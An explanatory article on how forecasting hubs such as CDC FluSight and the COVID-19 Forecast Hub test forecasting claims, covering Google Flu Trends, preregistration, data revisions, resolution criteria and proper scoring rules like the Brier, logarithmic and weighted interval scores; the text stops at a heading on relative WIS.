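# Verifying AI forecasting claims with the methods of forecasting hubs

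## What a forecasting claim says and how a forecasting hub tests it

A forecasting hub is a project that collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, in one format and before anyone knows the outcomes, then combines and scores them. Researchers first built hubs for infectious disease, where dozens of teams had rival models of the same epidemics. The same procedure can test claims by companies and researchers that an AI system predicts epidemics, storms or world events better than experts do. Whoever makes the claim does not choose the questions, dates or scoring.

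### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu levels from Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published a weekly figure for the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness, meaning flu symptoms with or without a laboratory test. That figure arrived one to two weeks late, while Google's estimate of the same share took about a day. Google's estimate was technically a nowcast, an estimate of the present state of something whose data arrive late or incomplete.

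In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) used weekly counts of the 50 million most common US search queries to estimate the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They tested how closely each query on its own followed that percentage in nine regions. They then ranked the queries and added up the top 45, the number whose sum best matched weeks left out of the fitting. The final model was one linear equation, logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε, where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P).

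Over the 128 weeks that Ginsberg and colleagues used to build the model, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures. The correlation was 0.97 over 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, which they had not used in any earlier step.

Google's model missed the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which spread outside the usual season, and Google rebuilt it that year. In the winter of 2012–13, the rebuilt model's estimate of flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's, an error that Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) judged largely avoidable in *The Parable of Google Flu*. From August 2011, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A simple model that used only the CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year was more accurate. Its average error against the CDC's percentage was 0.311 points, compared with 0.486 for Google's. Even CDC data three weeks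 old estimated current flu more accurately than Google's model did.

Lazer and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is overfitting. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries will track flu by chance, and searches about high school basketball ranked among the top 100. The second is that Google kept changing its product. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses for symptom searches. Either change could increase flu searches without an increase in flu. The evidence for this second explanation is circumstantial. Searches about flu treatments, and about telling a cold from flu, rose and fell with the system's errors. Google never published the 45 queries, so outsiders could not settle the matter.

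### A story, a back-test and a live test

People can support a forecasting claim in three ways, and the Google case contains all of them.

The weakest evidence for a forecasting claim is an output picked out after an outbreak or a war because it came before the event. Ginsberg and colleagues gave a mild example when they showed that their model had picked up a sharp rise in flu in the Mid-Atlantic region by early February 2008 and a peak by March 3, both of which CDC data later confirmed. The team did make these estimates at the time, since it was sending its results to the CDC every week. But the example covers only one of nine regions, at four dates the team chose. A system that raises alarms constantly will also have raised one before every real outbreak, and only a full count of hits, misses and false alarms can distinguish it from a system that forecasts well.

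The correlation of 0.97 came from a back-test, a test on past events whose outcomes the tester already knows. Back-tests cost little and can cover years of data in an afternoon. Their persistent weakness is leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. Holding back 42 weeks of data prevented the crudest form of leakage, fitting the model to the answers. Some information could still leak, because the team had watched preliminary versions run through that same season before it validated the final one. This probably mattered little, since the choice of queries was automated. Other systems are far more exposed to leakage, especially language models, whose training text may describe the events they are supposed to predict.

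Even a clean back-test measures a model's accuracy only under the conditions it covers. The 42 weeks came from an ordinary flu season, before Google's changes to search.

In a prospective or live test, the forecaster records every forecast before its outcome exists. Google Flu Trends went through such a test more or less by accident, when outsiders compared the estimates Google published with the figures the CDC published afterwards. Nobody had agreed in advance on a score or on a baseline, a simple forecast that any useful system should beat. This may partly explain why an overestimate that began in August 2011 drew wide attention only in 2013. Live tests are also slow, because a flu model gets only one season a year.

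Stories persuade people partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read that one of the endings had happened, a different ending for each group, so only one of these groups read the true ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been. Students who had read that the British won gave a British victory a probability of 57.2%, compared with 33.8% among students who had read no ending. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

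Some of that gain could be reasonable, since an outcome carries information about what led to it. That justification doesn't apply to Fischhoff's second experiment, in which he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The reported ending still came out 9.2 points higher.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them, without warning, to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

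The size of hindsight bias is still unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 study. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found 0.12. Forecasts are worth writing down whichever figure is closer to the truth, because a dated file shows what was predicted without relying on anyone's memory.

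### From a prize contest to a hub

In November 2013, after Google's widely reported overestimate, the CDC announced a public contest to forecast the coming flu season. Biggerstaff, Alper and colleagues (2016) describe the rules in *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention's predict the 2013–2014...*. Teams had to use digital data, such as Twitter posts or search counts, and submit nine forecasts, one every two weeks, from December to March. The CDC defined each target, the exact quantity or event to forecast, in advance. For instance, it defined the start of the season as the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which flu-like illness accounted for more than 2.0% of doctor visits.

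Nine teams completed the contest. According to *CDC's "Predict the Flu Season Challenge" Could Keep You Well* (2014), five of them used Google Flu Trends data, including the winner, Jeffrey Shaman's group at Columbia University, which combined it with the CDC's own figures. This fits another result from Lazer and colleagues. Google's signal was a poor substitute for official data, but adding it to the late CDC data cut the average miss from 0.311 to 0.232. The prize is weak evidence that Google's data improves forecasts, since a panel of judges awarded it and only 65 of the 100 basic points depended on the accuracy, timeliness and reliability of the forecasts. The rest were for the description of the method and geographic scope.

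The contest grew into FluSight, the CDC's yearly forecasting exercise, which ranks models by numerical scores. For the 2021–22 season, its organisers changed the main target from flu-like illness to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) explains that they did this because COVID-19 had changed when people go to the doctor and its continued spread made flu-like symptoms harder to interpret.

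The Reich Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which had worked on FluSight for years, founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020 and began collecting forecasts in April. The lab modeled the hub on FluSight, as it acknowledges in *Citing the Forecast Hub*. When the hub stopped accepting submissions in May 2024, its archive held more than 100 million rows of forecasts. Successor hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) use the same kind of forecast and the same range of weeks as FluSight, according to the *RSV forecast hub*.

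### One week in a hub

The round of Wednesday, February 11, 2026 shows how a forecasting hub works. The CDC had published the targets and rules in the *FluSight 2025-2026* repository before the season's first deadline in November. The main target was the number of patients admitted to hospitals with laboratory-confirmed flu in a week running from Sunday to Saturday. Teams could forecast it for the whole country, each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Under the rules, the actual numbers would come from a federal dataset of weekly hospital reports.

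That Wednesday, the CDC released admissions data up to the previous Saturday, February 7. Teams then had until 11 p.m. Eastern Time to submit forecasts for the weeks ending February 14 (the current week), February 21, February 28 and March 7. They could also submit figures for the week ending February 7 to check their own calibration. The CDC does not score those figures, because it releases that week's data on the day of the deadline.

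Each forecast is a set of quantiles, values that the outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. In an entry from October 2023, a University of Massachusetts model gave 13.2 as its 15% quantile for Alabama's admissions that week, meaning a 15% chance of about 13 admissions or fewer. The full set of quantiles shows the forecast's uncertainty as well as its best guess. Every team uses the same file layout, with columns for the model, date, place, week, quantile and value, so a program can compare a university's model with a company's without anyone having to interpret either. The files are in a public repository.

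The organisers then combine the submissions into an ensemble, a single forecast made from those of several models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found the FluSight ensemble among the top performers in every season studied. The CDC publishes forecasts for the public along with warnings about the data. For example, the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) warned that fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week, both nationally and in 28 jurisdictions, including California, Texas and New York.

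The hub then waits for the counts. Under the usual Wednesday release, the count for the week ending February 14 was due on February 18, and the last of the four on March 11. Evaluators then compute each forecast's weighted interval score (WIS), a penalty that grows when the forecast's intervals are too wide or miss the outcome. They compare each model's score with a baseline's and average over places and weeks. Submissions for the season were due to end on May 20, and the CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) came out on September 30.

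### What a testable claim has to state

A hub could not score a company's claim that its system "predicts flu better than the experts." A testable claim has to specify the system, the targets, how far ahead the system forecasts, whom it outperforms, and by which score. A FluSight entry specifies all five before the first forecast, while the 2009 account of Google Flu Trends specified only some of them.

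| The claim must state | Google Flu Trends, 2009 | A FluSight entry, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | A model with 45 unpublished queries | A named model with dated files |
| Which targets | Share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, nine US regions | Weekly confirmed flu admissions, by state and nationally |
| How far ahead | The current week, 1–2 weeks before the CDC's report | The current week and the next three |
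| Better than whom | Faster than the CDC; no rival estimate for accuracy | A baseline, the other teams and the ensemble |
| By which score | Correlation | Weighted interval score |

A true statement can mislead if it is vague about any of these, including the horizon. In the CDC's first contest, flu-like illness peaked in the last week of December 2013. Of the 13 forecasts due on December 2, one placed the peak within a week of the right date. By January 30, 11 of the 13 did, but the peak was then a month in the past. Most of the teams could truthfully say that they had identified the peak, but for most of them that claim would have meant very little.

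The choice of score can hide just as much. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether their levels match, so an estimate that was twice the truth every week would have a correlation of 1. The 2009 correlation of 0.97 therefore didn't rule out the kind of error that made headlines in 2013. A score based on the size of the errors would at least have been affected by it.

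The system also has to stay the same, or each version needs its own record. Google replaced its model in 2009 and changed it again in October 2013, while the search engine it relied on changed constantly. The first model produced the correlation of 0.97, and the second produced the doubled estimate of 2012–13.

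## Fixing the question, the data and the deadline before the outcome

If evaluators choose the details of a forecasting test after seeing the outcomes, they can make a system look better without changing any of its forecasts. For example, they can pick the dataset that best matches the forecasts, or leave out the weeks the system skipped. Hubs therefore publish these details before the outcomes are known, along with their rules for missing forecasts and their plan for analysing the results.

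### The target and the horizon

Each target needs a named source of truth, the dataset that will be used to determine the outcome (for FluSight, the federal hospital data), because the same quantity can have more than one published value. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) let teams forecast case and death counts from either the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) or Johns Hopkins University. They scored all the forecasts against both sources, but had declared in advance that the ECDC counts were primary.

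FluSight also accepts forecasts of the peak week. The CDC's rules for 2025–26 define it as the week with the most admissions "during the 2024-2025 season", which was already over. The wording is presumably left over from the year before and probably confused nobody, but a similar mistake in a company's report on its own forecasts would let the company choose between two answers. The same rules do cover the rarer problem of a tie. If two weeks share the highest count in a state, the CDC won't score peak-week forecasts for that state.

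The horizon also needs exact dates, because "one week ahead" can mean different numbers of days. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, forecasters submitted on Mondays for weeks that ended on Saturdays, so their forecasts for one to four weeks ahead were made 5, 12, 19 and 26 days before those weeks ended. FluSight's current Wednesday deadline makes its four horizons 3, 10, 17 and 24 days. In January 2023, FluSight moved its deadline from Monday to Tuesday, which shortened every horizon by a day mid-season. A comparison between two hubs, or between a hub and a company, can unintentionally mislead if it matches forecasts only by the number of weeks ahead.

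The data used to score forecasts can also stop being published, and start dates can change. The ECDC stopped publishing its daily COVID-19 data on December 14, 2020, five days before the German and Polish study ended. Bracher and colleagues took the last week's figures from the two national health authorities, whose data had matched the ECDC's until then. In the United States, the CDC's charts of flu admissions have a gap from April 27 to October 31, 2024, when hospitals did not have to report. The CDC's first version of the rules for the 2025–26 FluSight season set the start for October 15, and a later version moved it to November 19.

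The Flu MetroCast Hub, which collects flu forecasts for US cities, published a rule for handling an interruption in its data before its first deadline. A federal government shutdown had stopped the release of federal data on emergency department visits. If the shutdown was still in effect on November 19, 2025, the hub would accept forecasts only for New York City and add the other places once the federal data returned.

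### The format, the deadline and missing forecasts

FluSight asks for 23 quantiles per forecast: 1%, 2.5%, 5% to 95% in steps of 5 points, 97.5% and 99%. The 50% quantile is the median, and the other 22 pair up into 11 intervals. For example, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

Forecasts in a common format still need to be checked for consistency. The German and Polish hub collected forecasts of both weekly new cases and the running total. One week ahead, the two should be equivalent, since the new total is the last known total plus that week's new cases, but the hub's software did not enforce this. One model, Epi1Ger, had an average WIS of 5,709 for new German cases and 11,264 for the total, where lower is better. A reader who saw only the first score would get a very different impression of the model from one who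 saw only the second.

Hubs keep forecast files in public repositories that date each forecast and record later changes. The current COVID-19 Forecast Hub accepts files only from people whom a team has named in advance, and its software adds each file automatically once it passes the format checks. By May 2022 the original US hub held more than 6,600 forecast files from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Outsiders can score these files. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* used copies of the repository downloaded every Sunday and compared each forecast with the outcome on its target date. If a company says that its model predicted a surge in Texas, a reader can check the numbers in that week's file.

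Deadlines need a rule for late submissions, because an extra day can bring extra data. Bracher and colleagues asked for forecasts by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, using data up to Monday. They accepted late submissions until Wednesday, or later after a technical failure, and recorded each delay. They also recomputed their combined forecasts with every late or excluded submission put back in, and the scores barely changed.

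Missing forecasts are harder to deal with. A team that submits only when the epidemic looks predictable will have a better average score than one that submits every week. Bracher and colleagues announced beforehand that a missing forecast would receive the worst score that any other forecaster got for the same target and week, so a team could not improve its score by skipping a difficult week. The CDC has been more lenient. In its guidance for an earlier FluSight season, it told teams to use their judgement about which targets to submit and suggested that they might withhold forecasts they believed to be poorly calibrated. That makes sense for a public health service, which does not want to publish bad forecasts, but it weakens the test.

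FluSight partly makes up for this by requiring a minimum share of forecasts. The *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* included only models that covered at least 75% of the requested state-level forecasts. Three models fell short in the first season and 12 in the second. Teams could also label a model "other", which kept it out of both the ensemble and the evaluation. A model's absence from a FluSight ranking is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy.

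### Counts that change after publication

Official counts change because hospitals report late and agencies correct mistakes. Suppose an agency reports 80 admissions this week and later corrects the figure to 100. Next week's final figure is also 100. A very simple model predicts that next week's count will be the same as this week's.

| Test of the same model | This week's count, as the model sees it | Forecast for next week | Final count | Miss |
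|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 80 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Back-test on corrected data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Back-test on the data of the time | 80 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The back-test on corrected data makes the model look perfect because the model starts from a number that nobody had at the time. A rival that expected late reports and forecast 90 in a live test would miss by 10, half the simple model's miss in the same test. But the company behind the simple model could compare its own back-test with the rival's live record and report a miss of 0 against 10.

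Real revisions can be this large. According to *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, the first report for one US region in the third week of 2015 put flu-like illness at 6.2% of doctor visits, but the figure was revised to 5.6% a week later and finally settled at 5.0%. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* explains that counts usually rise as late reports arrive, while percentages can move either way because late reports change the numerator and denominator at different rates. First reports of flu-like illness tend to be too low early in the season and too high towards its end, according to *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*. A model that relies on them early on will tend to predict a peak that is too low and too late, a problem that doesn't arise in a back-test on final data.

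The remedy is to keep data vintages, copies of a dataset as it stood on given dates. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that gives every figure two dates: the day the events happened and the day the database issued the figure. A tester can retrieve everything the database held on, say, September 28, 2020, and fit the model to that. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* did this for each forecast date. A simpler method is to move each old version of the data to an archive folder and add the date to the file name, as the Flu Scenario Modeling Hub does. But someone has to start the archive before the revisions happen, and many agencies keep no convenient public record of past versions, so nobody can now run a fair back-test over past years with their data.

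Some researchers use final data on purpose. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* fitted and tested its models on data downloaded in July 2022, after the last forecast date, and described this as an idealised setting. This is a reasonable way to test whether case counts could help predict hospital admissions at all, but it can't show how accurate the forecasts would have been if made at the time.

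How much vintages matter depends on the dataset. In FluSight's state-level data, 94% of revisions in 2021–22 and 83% in 2022–23 changed a weekly count by fewer than 10 admissions. A back-test on final data would have gained little advantage from most of these revisions, although 10 admissions is a lot for a small state in a quiet week. The outcome data also need a specified vintage, so the FluSight evaluators scored the 2021–22 season against data as of September 12, 2022, and the 2022–23 season against data as of June 13, 2023.

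Organisers can also choose a target that agencies seldom revise. Bracher and colleagues therefore counted cases by the day they reached the national authorities instead of the day symptoms began. But forecasters then have to predict the reporting system as well as the epidemic. On November 24, 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Only two teams, both based in Poland, adjusted for this.

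Vintages protect only archived data. Even when the case counts are archived, a language model that searches the web during a back-test can find pages written after the forecast date.

### A registered study in Germany and Poland

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan of a study in a public registry before the results exist. Bracher and colleagues deposited theirs on October 8, 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Thirteen teams took part in the study, which ran until December 19 and covered the start of the second wave of COVID-19 in both countries. The plan fixed the primary data source, the rule for missing forecasts, the WIS as the main score, and a "same as last week" forecast as the baseline. It also fixed the main ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile.

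For new German cases one week ahead, the median ensemble had an average WIS of 8,094, compared with 12,998 for the baseline. Two weeks ahead, the scores were nearly equal, at 25,017 and 25,543. Beyond one or two weeks, almost no model was meaningfully better than the baseline at forecasting cases in either country. Deaths were easier to predict because they follow infections by several weeks, and the ensemble and several models beat the baseline for deaths up to three or four weeks ahead. Most models were overconfident. The ensemble did well but did not clearly beat the best single models, and an average of guesses by experts and laypeople was often among the better entries.

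Part of the baseline's success was luck. Germany's cases stayed roughly level for about half of the study, which is what the baseline always predicts. Without a registered plan, organisers who wanted a more impressive result could have replaced the baseline with a weaker one. Bracher and colleagues later added two baselines, but labelled them as additions, and neither was consistently better than the first.

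Registration prevented the organisers from choosing an ensemble after seeing the scores. The study computed both a median ensemble and a mean ensemble, which averages the teams' quantiles. One week ahead, the median ensemble was better for German cases, with a WIS of 8,094 against 10,677. For Polish cases the mean ensemble was slightly better, with 8,320 against 8,862. Without registration, the organisers could have reported the median for Germany and the mean for Poland, and given a plausible reason for each. Registration also made it harder to drop disappointing results. The registered plan included forecasts three and four weeks ahead. During the autumn the organisers concluded that case forecasts that far ahead depended too much on restrictions that governments had not yet announced, but they still published the scores in a supplement.

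The plan let the organisers use their judgement to exclude implausible forecasts from the ensemble, and they logged these decisions in the public repository. The study was also short, which registration could not fix. It had only ten one-week-ahead outcomes for each series, too few to show much about which of two similar models is better.

### Questions about world events

An official count settles a flu forecast. It is harder to judge whether two countries have agreed a ceasefire by June 30, because leaders may announce a truce on June 29 that starts on July 2, or one that covers only a single front. The question therefore needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance that define what counts as a yes, the deadline, and the source used to decide.

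Even a question about a number needs such rules. On Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts on public questions, *What cumulative influenza-associated pediatric death total will CDC report* is settled by the 2025–26 total in the last eligible edition of the CDC's weekly flu report before April 30, 2026. Deaths that reach the CDC later do not count. Without these rules, the answer could have kept changing after forecasters thought the question was settled.

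A question can still fail if the named source stops publishing or events fit none of the outcomes its author imagined. The organisers can then annul it, which means cancelling it and scoring nobody. This is fair when the question is at fault, but it also lets whoever decides discard a badly wrong forecast. Ambiguous events are often surprising, so even honest annulments may remove more hard questions than easy ones. FluSight's rule on tied peaks avoids the problem because the CDC wrote it before the season. Nobody can list every case beforehand for world events, so the person who resolves questions should not see the forecasts, and the organisers should publish every annulment with its reason.

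Questions of the form "Will X happen by December 31?" have another weakness. They can resolve as yes on any day but as no only at the deadline, so early scoring includes only the events that happened. Suppose a test has 100 such questions, and 20 of the events will happen, ten of them by the end of June. One system gives every question a probability of 60%, and another gives every question 20%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and lower is better. On July 1, only ten questions have resolved, all as yes, so the first system scores 0.16 and the second 0.64. Once all 100 have resolved, the ranking reverses, with the first averaging 0.32 and the second 0.16. Waiting to score until every question with the same deadline has resolved avoids this bias.

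The time of the forecast matters as well. Metaculus' *What will be the CDC's In-Season Flu Severity Assessment for 2025-2026?* (2025) opened on July 1, 2025 and was due to close on April 30, 2026. By April, a forecaster has seen nearly the whole flu season. The question page therefore also lists a "spot scoring time", July 6, 2025, which lets evaluators compare the forecasts that stood on that day.

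FluSight leaves little choice of questions, since its list covers 53 places and four horizons, or 212 forecasts of the main target every week. World events have no such list, and a company that writes its own questions can favour subjects its system handles well, or fill the test with unlikely events that any cautious forecaster would get right. It can also ask a thousand questions and publish only the hundred it did best on. To prevent this, someone independent should write the questions or draw them from a larger pool by a published rule, and the results should include every question.

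### What a deadline proves

A dated public file proves that a set of numbers existed by a particular time only if the date is reliable. Git, the software behind most of these repositories, takes the date of a change from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. The hosting service's record of when the file arrived is much better evidence, as are copies that other people downloaded at the time.

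Part of the outcome may already have happened by the deadline. When FluSight's Wednesday deadline passes, the first target week has only three days left, and hospitals have already admitted many of that week's flu patients. The official count doesn't exist yet, but a team with access to hospital records could know part of it.

A deadline also doesn't limit how many models a group can enter. On February 11, 2026, 29 groups had 37 forecasts eligible for the FluSight ensemble, so some groups had more than one. Groups can have good reasons to enter several models, but the best-scoring one will look better than it is, partly because of luck. A claim about one entry should include the number of others the same group submitted.

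The file does not show how a team arrived at its numbers, which is its most important limitation for claims about AI. The original US COVID-19 hub placed no restrictions on the information or code behind a forecast. A person could look at a model's output on the afternoon of the deadline, decide it was too low and raise it, and the entry would still be valid. This is fine for a hub that wants the best forecast it can get, but it matters a great deal if a company then credits the result to a system working alone. To support that claim, the company would have to record every human change or let an outsider run a frozen version of the system.

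## Scoring probability forecasts

A score turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Evaluators want a proper score, one under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Without one, a company could improve its results by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

### Yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who reports a probability q gets a Brier score of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability is p. The score they should expect is

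p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the report, and it is lowest, at zero, when q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21, and reporting 90% instead raises that to 0.25. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) call a score strictly proper if the honest forecast has a better expected score than every other forecast. In *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel credits Brier with showing in 1950 that weather forecasters cannot game the squared error.

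The other term, p(1 − p), remains even if the forecaster knows the exact probability. It is 0.25 for a coin flip but about 0.02 for an event with a 2% chance. A company that reports an average Brier score of 0.02 may therefore have simply forecast 2% for each of many rare events. Some tournaments adjust Brier scores for question difficulty for this reason.

Companies often prefer to report the percentage of correct calls, counting a call as correct if the system gave what happened a probability above 50%. Suppose 100 events each have a 60% chance of happening, the forecaster knows this, and 60 of them happen. The table compares an honest forecast with a timid one and an exaggerated one.

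| Reported probability | Correct calls | Average probability given to what happened | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 50.2% | 0.248 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 52% | 0.240 |
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 0.400 |

The percentage of correct calls is the same in every row, so it is not strictly proper. A forecaster can claim certainty without lowering it, even though 40 of the 100 "certain" events did not happen. Averaging the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes is worse, because claiming certainty raises that average. Only the Brier score in this table is best when the forecaster reports an honest probability.

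### Confident misses

The logarithmic score is −ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. Lower is better, but some evaluators leave out the minus sign, which makes higher better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

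The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank the same two systems differently. If 98 of 100 events happen, a system that gave every event a 99.99% probability gets a better Brier score than one that gave every event 90% (0.020 against 0.026, where lower is better). But the system that gave 90% gets the better logarithmic score (0.149 against 0.184), because each of the other system's two misses scores 9.21.

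Which score is fairer depends on how people use the forecasts. If they treat 99.99% as permission to stop preparing, the harsher penalty makes sense. But with an infinite penalty, one typing error can outweigh a year of good forecasts. FluSight, which used the logarithmic score in its earlier seasons, dealt with this by limiting the penalty for any one forecast to 10. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the limit makes the score improper. Once an outcome's probability is low enough to incur the maximum penalty, a forecaster can cut it to zero without increasing the penalty and move the difference to more likely outcomes.

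Until its 2018–19 season, FluSight also used a "multibin" version of the score, which added up the probabilities of all outcomes close to the real one to give credit for forecasts accurate enough for practical use. But suppose a forecaster believes that flu has a 45% chance of being low, a 10% chance of being moderate and a 45% chance of being high, and that the score accepts neighbouring categories. Putting 100% on moderate then guarantees a perfect score, although the forecaster considers it the least likely outcome.

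### From one interval to the weighted interval score

Hub forecasts of hospital admissions come as intervals, which need a different kind of score. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, the interval score is

IS = (U − L) + (2/α) × max(L − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − U, 0).

Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the interval, half on each side, so α = 0.2 for an 80% interval. The first term penalizes width. The other two penalize an outcome below L or above U, and these penalties grow with the outcome's distance from the interval.

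If a forecaster raises the upper end of an 80% interval by one admission, the extra width adds 1 to the score. If the outcome is above the new upper end, the penalty for missing it also falls by 2/α = 10, for a net improvement of 9. Raising the upper end therefore improves the expected score only while the outcome has more than a 10% chance of exceeding it. The forecaster does best by stopping at the value they believe the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, which is the intended upper end of an 80% interval.

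The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues define it as

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where m is the median, K is the number of intervals, ISₖ is the interval score of interval k, αₖ is that interval's α, and Σ means the sum over all K intervals. For FluSight, K is 11, and the intervals run from a 10% interval (α = 0.9) to a 98% interval (α = 0.02). *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasts from wastewater data, calls the WIS the de facto standard for probability forecasts of epidemics.

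An example with one interval shows the trade-off between the interval's width and the risk that the outcome falls outside it. Two forecasters both give a median of 100 admissions, but forecaster A gives an 80% interval of 80–120 and forecaster B gives one of 60–140.

| Outcome | WIS of A (80–120) | WIS of B (60–140) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | (½ × 5 + 0.1 × 40) / 1.5 ≈ 4.3 | (½ × 5 + 0.1 × 80) / 1.5 = 7.0 |
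| 130 | (½ × 30 + 0.1 × (40 + 10 × 10)) / 1.5 ≈ 19.3 | (½ × 30 + 0.1 × 80) / 1.5 ≈ 15.3 |

If the outcome is 105, both intervals contain it and A scores better because its interval is narrower. If the outcome is 130, A is penalized for missing by 10 admissions. A scores better than B for any outcome between 76 and 124, and worse outside that range. One week is therefore weak evidence of which is the better forecaster.

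Evaluators can split the WIS into penalties for width, for forecasting too low and for forecasting too high. At 130, A's score is 2.7 for width plus 16.7 for forecasting too low, while B's is 5.3 for width plus 10.0 for forecasting too low.

The WIS approximates an older score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which requires the full probability distribution:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx.

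F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 if not. For each x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or less?", and the integral adds up these scores over every possible x. With many equally spaced quantiles, the WIS is close to the CRPS. If a forecaster gives only one number, both scores equal the distance between that number and the outcome. Both are in the units of the data, here hospital admissions.

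Raw WIS values from different studies may not be comparable, even for the same data, because studies can define the score differently. An early version of the paper by Bracher, Ray and colleagues used a slightly different formula, which would give A a score of 4.5 at 105 instead of 4.3. A 2014 energy forecasting competition used a score equal to half the WIS.

### When the WIS and the logarithmic score disagree

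The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, while the weighted interval score (WIS) also accounts for how far the forecast was from that outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190. The first has a mean of 60 and gives a 95% chance of 118 or fewer. The second has a mean of 80 and gives a 95% chance of 128 or fewer. Lower is better on both scores. The second forecast has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. The first has the better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69) because it is more spread out and gave 190 a slightly higher probability.

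They suggest that if the number were hospital beds, the second forecast would have been more useful because it called for more preparation. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, also use hospital beds as an example, but they argue for the logarithmic score because a planner may prefer too much caution to too much confidence. Both arguments are reasonable. A hospital would have been slightly better off with the second forecast, but both forecasts gave 190 a probability below 0.01%, a failure that the logarithmic score penalises more heavily.

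The logarithmic score is impractical for hubs because, when an outcome falls outside a team's 98% interval, the file doesn't show what probability the team gave it, and the score can't be computed without guessing. In a hub that covers about 50 states, this would happen about once a week even to a perfectly calibrated model. Hines and colleagues therefore had to use two scores in their ten-season review of FluSight: a form of the logarithmic score for the seasons up to 2019–20 and a form of the WIS for those since 2021–22. The two sets of scores can't be compared to tell whether flu forecasting has improved.

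The choice of score affects some models much more than others. Bracher, Ray and colleagues evaluated 26 models from FluSight's 2016–17 season with several scores. Two models from the FluOutlook group did fairly well on the WIS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes. The same three models ranked best on every score.

### Relative WIS
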